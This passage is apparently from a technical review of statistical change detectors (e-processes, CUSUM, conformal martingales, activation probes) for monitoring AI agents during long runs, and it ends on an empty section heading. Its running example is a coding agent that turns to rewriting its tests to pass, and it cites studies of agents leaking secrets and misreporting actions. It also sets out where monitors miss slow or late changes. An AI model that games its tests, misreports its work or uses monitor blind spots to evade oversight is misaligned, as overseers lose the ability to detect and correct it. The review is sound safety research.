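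Her wealth is an example of an e-process. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022) define an e-process in *E-detectors* as a non-negative process whose expected value is at most 1 at any stopping time, under every distribution the null hypothesis allows. The likelihood ratio is the special case in which b = f₁/f₀.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, limits how often luck alone can make her rich. Suppose she stops playing when her wealth first reaches 1/a, or at observation *n* if it has not done so by then. Her expected wealth on stopping is still at most 1. Let P be the probability that she reached 1/a. In those cases she holds at least 1/a, and otherwise she holds at least nothing, so

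P · (1/a) ≤ expected wealth on stopping ≤ 1,

and P is at most a. Since this is true for every *n*, the probability that her wealth ever reaches 1/a is also at most a.

With a = 0.05, the threshold is 20. A monitor can check the gambler's wealth after every token, and at most 5% of normal runs will raise an alarm, however long they last.

### Six bets on a probe score

Suppose a probe gives each agent step a score *s* between 0 and 1. The engineer assumes that in a normal run the average of the next score, given all the earlier ones, never exceeds 0.2. She assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, and the scores may depend on each other. A suitable bet is

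b(s) = 1 + λ(s − 0.2),

where λ is between 0 and 5, so that the payoff cannot be negative. If the average of *s* is at most 0.2, the average payoff is at most 1. With λ = 2 the payoff is 0.6 + 2s, and six steps might go as follows.

| Step | Score | Payoff | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 4.61 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 10.14 |
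| 6 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.33 |

The wealth passes 20 at step 6 and the monitor raises the alarm.

The gambler may change λ at each step, as long as she chooses it using only past scores. More elaborate payoffs would not help her. *Sequential testing of conditionally constrained hypotheses*, a 2026 paper, proves that for null hypotheses of this kind, given any e-process, some sequence of linear bets does at least as well on every possible stream.

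However, she is slow to detect a change that comes late. The coding agent from the earlier sections behaves normally for 65 steps. If each of those steps scores 0.1, her wealth shrinks to 0.8⁶⁵, about one two-millionth. If the scores then jump to 0.8, her wealth takes 23 bad steps to reach 20, compared with four if the agent had misbehaved from the start. Wald's test without its lower boundary has the same problem.

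### A new gambler at every step

Shin and colleagues solve this problem much as Page did, by starting again. Their e-detector starts a new e-process at every observation, so one gambler always begins just after the change with her stake intact. When all the gamblers use the same bets, their total wealth follows a simple recursion:

Rₙ = (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) · bₙ(Xₙ), R₀ = 0.

This is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic with a payoff in place of the likelihood ratio. Tracking only the richest gambler gives a version of CUSUM.

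The argument that bounds the ARL of the Shiryaev-Roberts rule still works, even if the scores are not independent. By the alarm time T, T gamblers have each brought a stake of 1, and under the null hypothesis none of them can expect a profit, so their expected total wealth at the alarm is at most E[T]. That total is also at least the threshold *c*, so the ARL, E[T], is at least *c*. For example, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an ARL of at least 1,000 observations.

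In the example, the total settles at 4 while the scores stay at 0.1. After the scores jump to 0.8, the total passes 1,000 on the seventh step, whether the jump came at step 66 or step 6,600. The CUSUM version can use the same threshold, but it never raises the alarm sooner because it tracks only the richest gambler's money, which can't exceed the total. If the baseline distribution is known, an engineer could use simulation to find a lower threshold for CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the sum when the baseline is unknown.

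Shin and colleagues demonstrate the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers' winning margins from 2010 to 2018. The average and spread of these margins varied from season to season, so no simple distribution fits them. They assumed only that margins stay within 80 points and that the weak team's average margin was at most −1. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, their detector raised the alarm in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

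The engineer also has to choose λ without knowing how large the change will be. She can run several e-detectors with different values of λ and average them, because the average of e-detectors is an e-detector. Picking whichever value of λ looks best in hindsight generally breaks the guarantee.

### A long average or no false alarm at all

A detector with an ARL of 1,000 steps still raises false alarms, so an engineer who uses alarms to halt agents may care more about the share of normal runs that contain any alarm.

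The argument about stakes also bounds the probability of a false alarm in a run of limited length. If counting stops at the alarm or at step N, whichever comes first, at most N gamblers have joined. The expected total is then at most N, so the probability of a false alarm within N steps is at most N/c. In a 100-step run, a threshold of 2,000 keeps this probability to at most 5%. With that threshold, the example detector raises the alarm on the eighth bad step, compared with the 23rd for the single gambler with the same guarantee.

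If a run has no maximum length, N/c grows without limit. Shin and colleagues point out that the gamblers can instead have unequal stakes that add up to at most 1. Their total wealth is then an ordinary e-process, so Ville's inequality applies to the whole run. But gamblers who join late start with tiny stakes, so late changes take longer to detect.

Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) show in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that, with stakes that shrink slowly enough, detecting a change after *t* normal observations takes ln *t* nats of extra evidence, plus a much smaller term. They also prove that any detector that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm must have a delay of order ln *t*, even if it knows both distributions. In the coding example, the change comes after 130,000 normal tokens, so the extra evidence is about ln(130,000) = 11.8 nats. If the tokens are independent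 and each provides ⅛ nat, collecting this evidence takes about 94 more tokens, which is negligible beside the 70,000 tokens of misconduct.

### Ranks and exchangeability

The limit of 0.2 requires some knowledge of the probe's scale. Conformal test martingales avoid this by betting on ranks. For each new score, the detector computes a p-value, the share of all scores so far that are no larger than the new one, with ties broken at random. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, the newest is equally likely to have any rank. Under that condition, as *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains, the p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. A fair bet is then

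b(p) = 1 + η(p − ½),

with η between −2 and 2. A gambler with positive η profits when new scores keep ranking above old ones.

The p-values have the same distribution for every exchangeable stream, so an engineer can simulate false alarms by feeding the detector uniform random numbers. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) develops this method, which can give a lower threshold than 1/a for a run of fixed length.

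Ranking each score against all past scores makes a change harder to detect over time, because the altered scores join the pool and later ones stop looking unusual. Liu and colleagues therefore rank each score against a fixed set of clean reference scores, an approach from earlier work, and reduce the gambler's winnings to allow for error in the estimated ranks. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, this error is at most about 0.043, so a gambler betting on a rise makes money only if the ranks average more than 0.543. On simulated data and corrupted photographs, their detector found shifts that came after 4,000 to 8,000 normal observations two to five times faster than earlier conformal methods did. However, its null hypothesis is stricter than exchangeability, because it requires independent scores from one distribution.

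Even exchangeability is a strong assumption for an agent's scores. It rules out any trend over the run and any tendency for neighbouring scores to resemble each other more than distant ones do. Xie finds it hard to justify for deployed language models, where users adapt to earlier responses and tools create feedback loops. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) questions the value of the assumption when the system under test produces the scores itself.

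The conditional-mean limit in the probe example is easier to satisfy because it allows trends and dependence as long as that mean stays below 0.2. A normal run can still violate this null hypothesis, though. Another option is to test the predictions that a model of normal behaviour makes about what should happen next. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) builds betting monitors that do this without requiring exchangeability or stationarity, but somebody has to supply the model.

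### The price in delay

After the change, the logarithm of a gambler's wealth grows by G = E₁[ln b(X)] per observation on average, so an e-detector with threshold *c* takes about ln(c)/G observations to raise an alarm. G corresponds to the information rate in CUSUM and cannot exceed the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

How far it falls short depends on the scores. If the probe outputs only 0 or 1, and the share of ones rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the best linear bet is exactly the likelihood ratio, and the gambler loses nothing by not assuming a distribution. If the scores are instead continuous and tightly clustered, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and their mean rises from 0.2 to 0.3, a CUSUM that knows both distributions gains 2 nats per observation. The best linear bet gains about 0.39, so it takes roughly five times as long to detect the change. The bet has to stay fair for every distribution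 between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.2, including one that produces a 1 a fifth of the time and a 0 otherwise, so a score of 0.3 counts only as weak evidence of a change.

A cautious limit adds to the delay. If normal scores average 0.1 and the engineer sets the limit at 0.2, a lasting rise to 0.18 still satisfies the null hypothesis, so the detector may never raise an alarm.

A limit that is too low causes false alarms. *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector on a small model solving school mathematics problems. At every token, the detector computes a score that combines uncertainty in the output probabilities with repetition in the text. It uses the same linear bet as the probe example. With the limit at 0.15, it flagged about 94% of the model's solutions. The researchers then raised the limit to 0.41, the 90th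 percentile of scores in healthy solutions. About 60% of flagged solutions were then failures, compared with 38% of all solutions, but the false alarm rate still exceeded the nominal 5%.

There are two likely reasons. First, the 90th percentile describes healthy scores overall, but the guarantee requires a limit on the average score given the recent past, and that average can be much higher in a repetitive stretch of text. Second, their detector resets at zero like a CUSUM, and with a reset, a threshold of 20 guarantees only an ARL of 20 tokens.

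The same experiments include a null hypothesis that is almost perfectly true and nearly useless. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the token's log-probability plus the distribution's entropy averages exactly zero. A test of this property has a sound mathematical basis, but a model stuck in a confident loop satisfies it too, because both terms are then close to zero. On artificial streams, a monitor built on this quantity caught 42% of such loops and flagged 63% of healthy text. (Its bound was not designed for repeated checking, which may explain the false alarms.)

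### E-valuator

*E-valuator*, first released in December 2025, applies these ideas to agents. At each step, it takes one number from a verifier, a separate model that estimates whether the run will succeed. For two tool-using agents, the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which read the tool calls so far and wrote a probability. For step-by-step reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4, the verifier was a model trained to score reasoning steps. All the scores therefore come from text, not from activations.

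The null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. The test statistic compares how probable the whole sequence of scores so far is among failing and successful runs:

Mₜ = p_fail(s₁, …, sₜ) / p_success(s₁, …, sₜ).

If both densities were known, this ratio would be an e-process, and on failing runs its logarithm would grow faster on average than that of any other e-process. The method estimates the ratio by training a separate logistic regression for each step to predict success from the scores up to that point, then converting the predicted odds into a density ratio with Bayes' rule. The scores can depend on each other in any way, because each regression uses the whole sequence up to its step.

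But an estimated ratio is no longer a fair bet, so the guarantee for a threshold of 1/a may not hold. The method takes a separate calibration set of successful runs, records the highest value that M reaches in each, and uses one of the largest of these maxima as the threshold. A binomial calculation determines which one, so that with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than a share α of future successful runs will exceed the threshold. This guarantee comes from the calibration runs, not from Ville's inequality. An engineer could set a threshold for a CUSUM or a smoothed probe score in the same way.

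The evaluation used three mathematics and three question-answering datasets, with 20% of the runs for calibration and the rest for testing. The false alarm rate stayed below the target on all six. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, one of the question-answering datasets, with a target of 40%.

| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
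| Verifier score, uncalibrated threshold | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier score, threshold from calibration runs | 12% | 36% |

On the mathematics set MATH, with a target of 30%, E-valuator flagged failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the alternatives took at least 6.8. Stopping runs when they were flagged kept 86% of the original accuracy and used 84% of the tokens. This gain is modest, because skipping a random 16% of runs would reduce both accuracy and token use to about 84% of their original levels. The best result on any dataset kept 90% of the accuracy and used 80% of the tokens.

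These false-alarm targets are far too high for a monitor that halts an agent, and stricter ones require more calibration data. The successful calibration runs must be independent and come from the same distribution as successful runs in deployment. There must also be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α) calibration runs. For an overall rate of 5%, which the method splits into α = 4.5% and δ = 0.5%, the threshold alone requires 116 successful runs, and fitting the regressions requires others. With fewer runs for the threshold, it is infinite and the monitor never raises an alarm.

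E-valuator tests whether a run belongs to the failing kind from the outset, so it is not a change detector either. On MATH, many of its alarms came after the first step. Detecting an agent that behaves well for 65 steps and then starts rewriting its tests is a different problem, and the experiments did not include such a case.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, doubt that the density ratio is worth estimating. They ran E-valuator and a simple rule on the same verifier scores. The simple rule raises an alarm at the first score below a calibrated threshold. On MATH, it caught roughly as many failures as the calibrated E-valuator and caught them earlier, about halfway through the solution. With the threshold of 1/a, E-valuator exceeded its false-alarm limit at targets of 5% and 10% for one of the two models tested, which confirms that the estimated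 ratio is not a fair bet.

This conflicts with E-valuator's comparison, in which a calibrated threshold on single scores caught far fewer failures. The two studies used different verifiers, and a stronger verifier might explain the difference, because accumulating evidence helps less when single scores already separate good runs from bad. The delays are also hard to compare, because Schirmer and colleagues average only over the failures that each monitor caught, as Itkin does in the first of his two measures.

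### Signals from the model itself

Little of this work uses a model's internal signals, and the work that does uses only the output probabilities. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the model's own token log-probabilities, which require no extra computation. At a false-alarm target of about 30%, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%.

In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) use betting to decide when a model has reasoned long enough. After each chunk of reasoning, they make the model give a provisional answer and compute one of three signals: its confidence, the entropy of the answer's first token, or how long the answer has stayed the same. One imaginary gambler bets that the signal will rise above its own slow-moving average, which would suggest the model has settled on an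 answer. A second bets that it will fall, which would suggest the model is not making progress. The monitor stops the reasoning when either gambler's wealth reaches a threshold.

With the third signal, which comes from the text of the answers, the method averaged 57% accuracy across 12 combinations of model and dataset, using half the usual tokens. The best version of a rival method, which needs 50 labelled examples for calibration, reached 44%. When the methods could stop only to accept an answer, not to give up, the gap narrowed to 57% against 54% (or 55%, depending on rounding).

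However, the guarantee applies to changes in the signal and does not directly cover wrong answers. A model whose confidence in an answer rises steadily violates the null hypothesis whether the answer is right or wrong. The same problem would arise with an activation probe. A test that limits false alarms about the probe's average to 5% also limits false accusations of misconduct to 5% only if the average stays low in every kind of honest run.

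As with CUSUM, no published study appears to have run an e-process or a conformal test martingale on activations during long agent runs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) replays sequential likelihood-ratio monitors on recorded agent runs, but these use task outcomes rather than activations. The mathematics would work for any bounded probe score, but evidence is still missing on how high that score can go in normal runs. Xie would start with the observable record of prompts, responses and tool outputs, and treat internal representations as an optional refinement, because they differ between models and many people who deploy a model cannot see them.

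## The case for watching what the agent does instead of its activations

Xie would monitor what a deployed model visibly does. Each interaction Xₜ = (Pₜ, Rₜ, Uₜ) consists of the prompt or context, the model's response, and subsequent feedback from a user, a tool or the environment. Later prompts depend on earlier responses, so the interactions form a dependent process. The analyst reduces each interaction to a score and runs a change detector on the scores.

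For such a stream, Xie suggests looking for a change in the score's distribution given the past, rather than in its overall distribution. In the coding example, the rise in the probe score at step 21 would then not count as a change, because the user had just asked for new tests, but the same rise at step 66 has no such explanation.

Xie prefers the visible record to internal representations partly because an auditor can check it. The article is a discussion piece with no experiments.

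### A CUSUM on step records

Dubey built a monitor of this kind and tested it on 2,823 agent episodes from three small open-weight models and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each step, the basic monitor receives 43 numbers: 32 encode the step's text, four summarise how improbable its tokens were, and seven describe the action, including how long it took and whether it returned an error.

An echo-state network, which is a recurrent network with fixed random weights and a trained linear output, predicts the next step's numbers from the steps so far. Dubey fits the output to healthy runs only, which takes 1.7 seconds. The squared prediction error qₜ measures how surprising a step is, and a CUSUM accumulates it:

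Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + z(qₜ) − κ),

where z standardises the error. If the standardised error averages about zero in healthy runs, subtracting a positive κ gives the downward drift that SafeDream's published increments lack. The text, token and action numbers each have their own CUSUM, and the monitor raises an alarm when the largest of the three passes a threshold. Dubey sets this threshold so that only a chosen share of healthy validation runs, such as 5%, ever exceed it. It therefore targets a false-alarm rate per run, not an average run length.

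Dubey tested the monitor by injecting faults at known steps. Across nine collections of runs, it caught between 48% and 100% of agents stuck in loops and between 17% and 100% of cascading tool errors. It did much worse when a tool returned the wrong document (0% to 20%) or garbled data (5% to 50%), because the agent keeps behaving normally. Adding features that compare each tool result with the query raised the detection of corrupted content from just under 30% to just under 60%.

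The advantage of accumulating evidence grew with the number of steps remaining after the fault. Dubey compared the CUSUM monitor with a simpler detector that measures how unusual each step is on its own. With at most three steps left, the CUSUM monitor caught 9 percentage points more of the faults. The gap was 14 points with four to eight steps left and 40 points with nine or more. Some of the gap may arise because the network uses earlier steps in its predictions, rather than from the CUSUM.

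The same pattern appeared in AFTraj-2K, an outside collection of 1,882 agent runs. When at least nine steps remained after the error, the CUSUM monitor caught 51% of failures and the simpler detector caught 17%. When three or fewer remained, neither caught any. Because 61% of the failures ended within three steps of the error, the monitor caught only 4.8% overall. The coding agent, which spends 35 steps rewriting its tests, would give a CUSUM far more steps in which to detect the problem.

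### Observable records also depend on the model

Dubey's monitor transferred poorly between models, even though it watches visible behaviour rather than model-specific activations. After calibration on a Qwen model, it scored close to chance on a Llama model with matching tasks, tools and faults (an AUC of 0.527) and raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the Llama model's own healthy runs raised the AUC to 0.885.

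The step record has the same format for every model, but its normal values differ. Dubey concludes that the healthy runs must come from the exact configuration in use, including the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. This weakens Xie's objection that internal representations differ between models. The objection that many people cannot see those representations still holds. Recalibration is also easy because it needs no examples of failure.

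Failures that arose naturally were even harder to detect. The agents failed in 11 of 30 runs at a high temperature. They stopped without an answer seven times, made up a figure three times and blended unrelated search results once. The monitors caught one of the three fabrications. They also ranked the failures no higher than healthy runs, with AUROCs of 0.31 to 0.42. Even after Dubey recalibrated the baseline at the same temperature, 36% of healthy runs set off an alarm. Eleven failures are too few for a precise estimate, but they suggest that results on injected faults may be a poor guide to natural ones.

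One alternative is to train on real outcomes. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trained a recurrent network on agent records, labelled only by whether the run succeeded, to predict failure within a chosen number of steps. At a nominal false-alarm rate of 10% of successful runs, the network caught between 56% and 93% of failures, depending on the benchmark. This approach requires collecting enough failures to train on, which Dubey's method avoids.

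### Checks that need no baseline

Some failures can be detected without statistics. A five-line check for an empty final answer caught all seven runs that stopped silently. Dubey also wrote a check that recalculates the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another that confirms the agent made every tool call the task required. The table compares these checks with the CUSUM monitor on the same runs.

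| | Failures caught | Healthy runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculated totals, normal temperature | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Totals and required calls, normal temperature | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| CUSUM monitor, normal temperature | 54% | 11 of 63 |
| Recalculated totals, high temperature | 65% | 0 of 38 |
| Totals and required calls, high temperature | 96% | 0 of 38 |
| CUSUM monitor, high temperature | 40% | 6 of 38 |

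Dubey designed the checks after looking at failures from the normal-temperature runs, so those runs are not a clean test. On 120 later runs with the checks frozen, recalculating totals caught 54% of failures, and also checking for the required calls raised this to 93%, with no false alarms in 64 healthy runs. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4.6%.

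Such checks only work where someone can write down what a correct run looks like. For the coding agent, a rule that flags any edit to a test file would fire during step 66 without needing to accumulate evidence. It would also fire at step 21, where the user had asked for the edit, unless it accounted for permission. And it would miss an agent that left the tests alone but made the module recognise the test inputs.

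Rules can also find misconduct in runs labeled as successes. Huang and colleagues checked a compact model of 359 customer-service runs against five rules for using tools and compared the suspected violations with the original records. They found violations in 21 of the 265 runs that the benchmark had scored as successes.

Dubey then used the deterministic checks to trigger repairs. The system rolled each flagged run back to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and reran it from there. Retrying without feedback fixed 16% of 55 wrong runs. Telling the agent which check had failed, without giving the right answer, fixed 45%. Adding the details of the error fixed only 36%, so the gain did not come from revealing the answer. Across all 120 runs in the experiment, naming the failed check raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and broke no correct runs.

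Some false alarms do less harm when the monitor rolls the agent back than when it halts the agent, because a rollback only makes the agent repeat a few steps. But a rollback helps only if the agent can do better on a second attempt and has not yet done anything irreversible. In a separate trial with 25 live runs, retrying after an alarm from the behavioural monitor fixed four of five cases of goal drift. It fixed no other kind of fault; a broken tool, for example, returns the same broken result when the agent retries.

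### Control charts for groups of agents

Observable behaviour can also be used to monitor many agents together. In *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026) asked simulated agents a fixed set of questions at regular intervals, converted the answers to vectors, and reduced the state of the whole group to one number, which they plotted on a Shewhart chart.

The agents learned from one another as facts in their environment changed. The chart flagged this learning as a fault when its limits were set during an initial period. It no longer did so when the limits were recalculated from the last 200 time points, but it also missed an agent that gradually began giving corrupted answers over 800 time points. A CUSUM with a moving baseline has the same weakness, because the baseline shifts along with any sufficiently slow change. Helm and colleagues suspect that no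 monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every slow attack. They expect the same problem with activations, though they did not test them.

### Do activations contain anything that the text does not?

Dubey accepts that activations work better than step records for anyone who holds the model's weights, but says that for everyone else the choice is "telemetry versus nothing". Information theory seems to contradict even the concession about activations, because a model computes them from the text in its context, so they should not reveal anything that the text does not.

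Let C be all the text in the model's context up to some token, and *h* the activations there. As *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains, the hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it. With fixed weights, *h* is therefore a function of C. The data-processing inequality then says that, for any property Y,

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; C),

where I is mutual information, the average amount that one variable reveals about another. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied this inequality to language models' representations of sentences.

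The same holds for the divergence that determines detection delay. If subscripts 0 and 1 mark the distributions before and after a change, the divergence of the text splits into two parts:

D(C₁‖C₀) = D(h₁‖h₀) + (average divergence of the text that remains once *h* is known).

The last term cannot be negative, so the activations contain no more evidence of the change than the text does. A detector with unlimited data and computing power could therefore do at least as well from the text alone as from the activations.

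However, the argument gives no reason to prefer text either. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different inputs always produce different hidden states. Under those conditions, the remaining term is zero, and text and activations contain the same information.

The inequality also assumes that the monitor sees the whole context. If a log leaves out the system prompt, the private reasoning or part of a tool's output, the activations can reveal what is missing.

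The argument also assumes that only the text affects the activations. In one experiment in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) added a random vector, with either a positive or a negative sign, to a model's hidden state. Their activation monitor learned to identify the sign, although the text contained no information about it.

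The weights must also be fixed. If a company replaces its model with one trained to cheat, the two may produce the same transcript for a hundred thousand tokens while their activations differ. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* found something similar: its probe tracked each model's training more closely than how often the model cheated.

Different models can also contain different information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's hidden states or another model's. Both kinds of classifier did equally well overall. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own states were more informative for factual knowledge, but not for mathematics.

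### What a limited monitor can use

Even when the inequality holds, it applies to an observer with unlimited computing power, which no real monitor has. Suppose an agent reports either that its tests passed or that they failed, and the four combinations of report and actual result are equally common. A report is false when it disagrees with the result.

Both facts are in the text, but a logistic regression that receives them as two separate inputs can do no better than chance, because reports of success are false half the time, and so are reports of failure. If the model has computed the disagreement as one entry of its activations, a linear probe can read it and gain the full ln 2, or 0.69 nats, per report, even though the model has added no information.

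Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made this idea precise. Let V be the set of predictors that an observer can use, and let H_V be the lowest average logarithmic loss that any of them achieves. The usable information in X about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X).

This quantity is ordinary mutual information when V is unrestricted, but processing X can increase the quantity when V is restricted. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the original, but few readers can use it until someone decrypts it. Alain and Bengio's early paper on probes, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), similarly describes neural networks as distilling useful representations rather than adding information.

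A CUSUM cannot detect even a large divergence in the text if its features don't capture it. The advantage of activations should therefore shrink as the text monitor becomes more capable. A large language model reading a transcript builds its own internal representations and may well notice that a report contradicts the test log. At the extreme, the monitor could run the transcript through the agent's own model and obtain the activations again.

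Oldfield and colleagues tested how much is lost when a model reprocesses a conversation in an altered form. They added a small trainable module to each of four models. The module switched on after a conversation ended and predicted whether the model would have answered differently without a user's hint. One version used the model's states from the original conversation. Other versions used states from the same model after it had processed a paraphrase of the conversation, the conversation pasted into a single message, or the original with an extra system prompt.

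The original states gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, and the pasted copies gave 0.95 to 0.97. Across all the tests, which included an agent reviewing code changes, the original states beat the best alternative by at most 0.014. The gap was often larger on examples where a paraphrase changed the model's behaviour. The "original" states were reconstructed by replaying the exact tokens, and a module trained on the live states performed almost identically. Anyone with the weights and a complete log can therefore get nearly all of the benefit of the live states after the run, although that is too late to stop it.

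A good test of an activation monitor would compare it with a monitor that sees only the text, to measure how much the activations add. *Conditional probing* (2021) proposes a comparison of this kind, in which the probe receives the baseline as well as the representation. Ruan and colleagues ran a similar test on agents and found that adding simple behavioural features to hidden states brought no improvement. They used only a few hand-picked features, so richer ones might still help.

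Without such a comparison, an activation monitor can seem to reveal something about a model when it only recovers information from the input. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that translates activations into words. On a set of factual questions with a Llama model, the method answered 64% correctly, the same share that the model answered correctly from the input text alone.

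### Warning before the action, and what the text leaves out

Supporters of activation monitoring can argue that it allows earlier detection, because activations are available before the agent has written anything. This may not matter for a single dangerous command, because a text filter can inspect the command before it runs. It matters more if the agent's intention shows up in the activations well before the command is written, or if the filter would not recognise the command as dangerous.

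There is only weak evidence that activations give a long warning before harm. In Raghav's experiment, in which one agent pressed another for a secret, the probe identified the leaking call with an AUROC of 0.96 on held-out scenarios with Qwen3-32B. The AUROC was 0.75 one call earlier, and 0.53, close to chance, for predicting whether the agent would ever leak the secret. Most of the evidence arrived in one observation immediately before the harm, which leaves a CUSUM little to accumulate. A word-frequency classifier trained on the same calls performed almost as well as the probe, so even the late warning did not depend on activations.

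*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) reports a similar pattern, using pairs of tasks that differed only in a fact that determined whether an action was authorised. Just after an agent read that fact, a linear readout of its activations predicted a later violation with an AUROC of 0.58, slightly better than the text monitors. After the agent finished reasoning but before it wrote the tool call, the readout reached 0.94, and text monitors did about as well.

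Activations had a clearer advantage when the agent's written reasoning was uninformative. Fayyazi and colleagues told some agents not to mention permissions in their reasoning, then tried to predict which agents would misreport their actions. The activation readout beat a monitor of the written reasoning by 0.16 AUROC (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.28). This is consistent with the data-processing inequality because the decisive fact was still in the agent's context, and a monitor can have the relevant text and still use it poorly.

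Other properties may never appear in a transcript, such as what a model would do in a situation it has not yet met. Oldfield and colleagues trained their module on conversations without a hint to predict whether the model would have changed its answer if it had seen one. The original states again gave better predictions than the altered versions. Similarly, an agent might be disposed from step 1 to rewrite its tests if the repair became hard enough, even while all its visible actions are still honest. A probe that detected this disposition would give an early warning, but its score would be high from the start, so a sequential detector would have no change point to find.

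## Whether a normal run has a stable baseline

A change detector needs a stable baseline for comparison. CUSUM subtracts a reference value that must be above the score's healthy average. A betting test assumes an upper bound on that average, and Dubey's monitor of step records learns from healthy runs what an ordinary step looks like. If the baseline keeps shifting during healthy runs, all three will raise false alarms.

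None of them requires the activations themselves to stay constant, though. A linear probe reads a single direction, so an activation with 2,048 entries can vary in the 2,047 dimensions orthogonal to it without changing the score. The score can vary too, as long as its average stays below the reference value. The important quantity is how far a well-behaved agent's score moves relative to the rise that misconduct would cause.

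### Why activations move in healthy runs

The coding agent's baseline is likely to shift. The agent reads files, edits them and runs tests, and each subtask produces a different kind of text. One failing test can add thousands of tokens of error log to the context. The context grows from a few thousand tokens to 200,000, unless the surrounding software replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). Within each step, the model may explore several options before choosing an action. The provider may also update the model between runs, and Dubey's experiments showed that a baseline can transfer badly from one model to another.

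Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, looked for such movement in the activations of two language models reading ordinary text, and compared them with an artificial stream built to be stationary. The real activations spread into more dimensions as the text went on, and the correlation between an activation and earlier ones depended on the position in the text. Both stayed nearly constant in the artificial stream. The preceding 500 tokens explained up to 80% of an activation's variance, so the context can account for most of the movement.

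Agents show something similar from turn to turn. In *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, Cui and Luo (2026) skipped single layers of a Qwen model during research, coding and table-processing tasks and measured how much the later layers changed. In the first turn, the effects were mostly local. By the fourth, skipping one layer disturbed many others, including the deepest. Each layer's update also mostly reinforced the activation it was added to during the first turn, but by the fifth, updates often alternated between reinforcing and reversing it. The role of the layer a probe reads may therefore change during a run. However, the evidence is mostly maps of a few trajectories and does not include a probe score.

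*Geometry of Divergence* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tracked one hidden state per turn in customer-service agents and in multi-turn mathematics and coding tasks. Failed runs tended to be longer, and longer runs accumulated more variance whether or not they were correct. A detector that measured the spread of the hidden states over the whole run would therefore flag long runs, including those that were going well.

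### How far particular directions move

Two studies followed single directions through conversations, which is closer to what a probe does. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) found a direction that separates a model's usual assistant manner from the other characters it can play. They projected each response's average activation onto this direction in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The projection moved far from the assistant end in conversations about therapy or the nature of AI, but only slightly in coding conversations.

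That is encouraging for a monitor of coding agents, but the curves are averages over up to 100 conversations. An average can stay flat while individual conversations go up and down, and a detector monitors one run at a time. The conversations were also far shorter than a 200,000-token run and had a simulated user who spoke at every turn.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more serious shift. They trained a logistic regression on Gemma 3 activations at the answer token to distinguish true from false answers to yes-or-no questions. They placed the same questions at different points in a conversation. After a user had announced that it was "opposite day" and the model had given a few reversed answers, the regression scored false answers as true and vice versa.

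The researchers retrained the probe with opposite-day examples, which fixed that failure. The probe still failed in a conversation about whether the model was conscious and in another in which the model claimed spiritual powers. Its scores for answers about those topics reversed, while its scores for general science answers stayed roughly the same. When the model played both sides of an argument, the scores alternated with the role. The scores shifted somewhat less in the 12-billion-parameter version than in the 27-billion one, and hardly shifted in the 4-billion one.

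A detector can track a baseline average that drifts, but if a direction reverses its meaning, CUSUM subtracts evidence that it should add. It is unclear how often this would happen in agent runs. Lampinen and colleagues used only a few conversations, most of which invited the model to play a role, and they found much weaker effects when similar material was presented as an explicit story. A coding agent reading error logs is probably closer to the story than to the role-play, but a planted instruction telling the agent to act as someone else would be closer to the role-play.

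### Healthy reasoning has change points of its own

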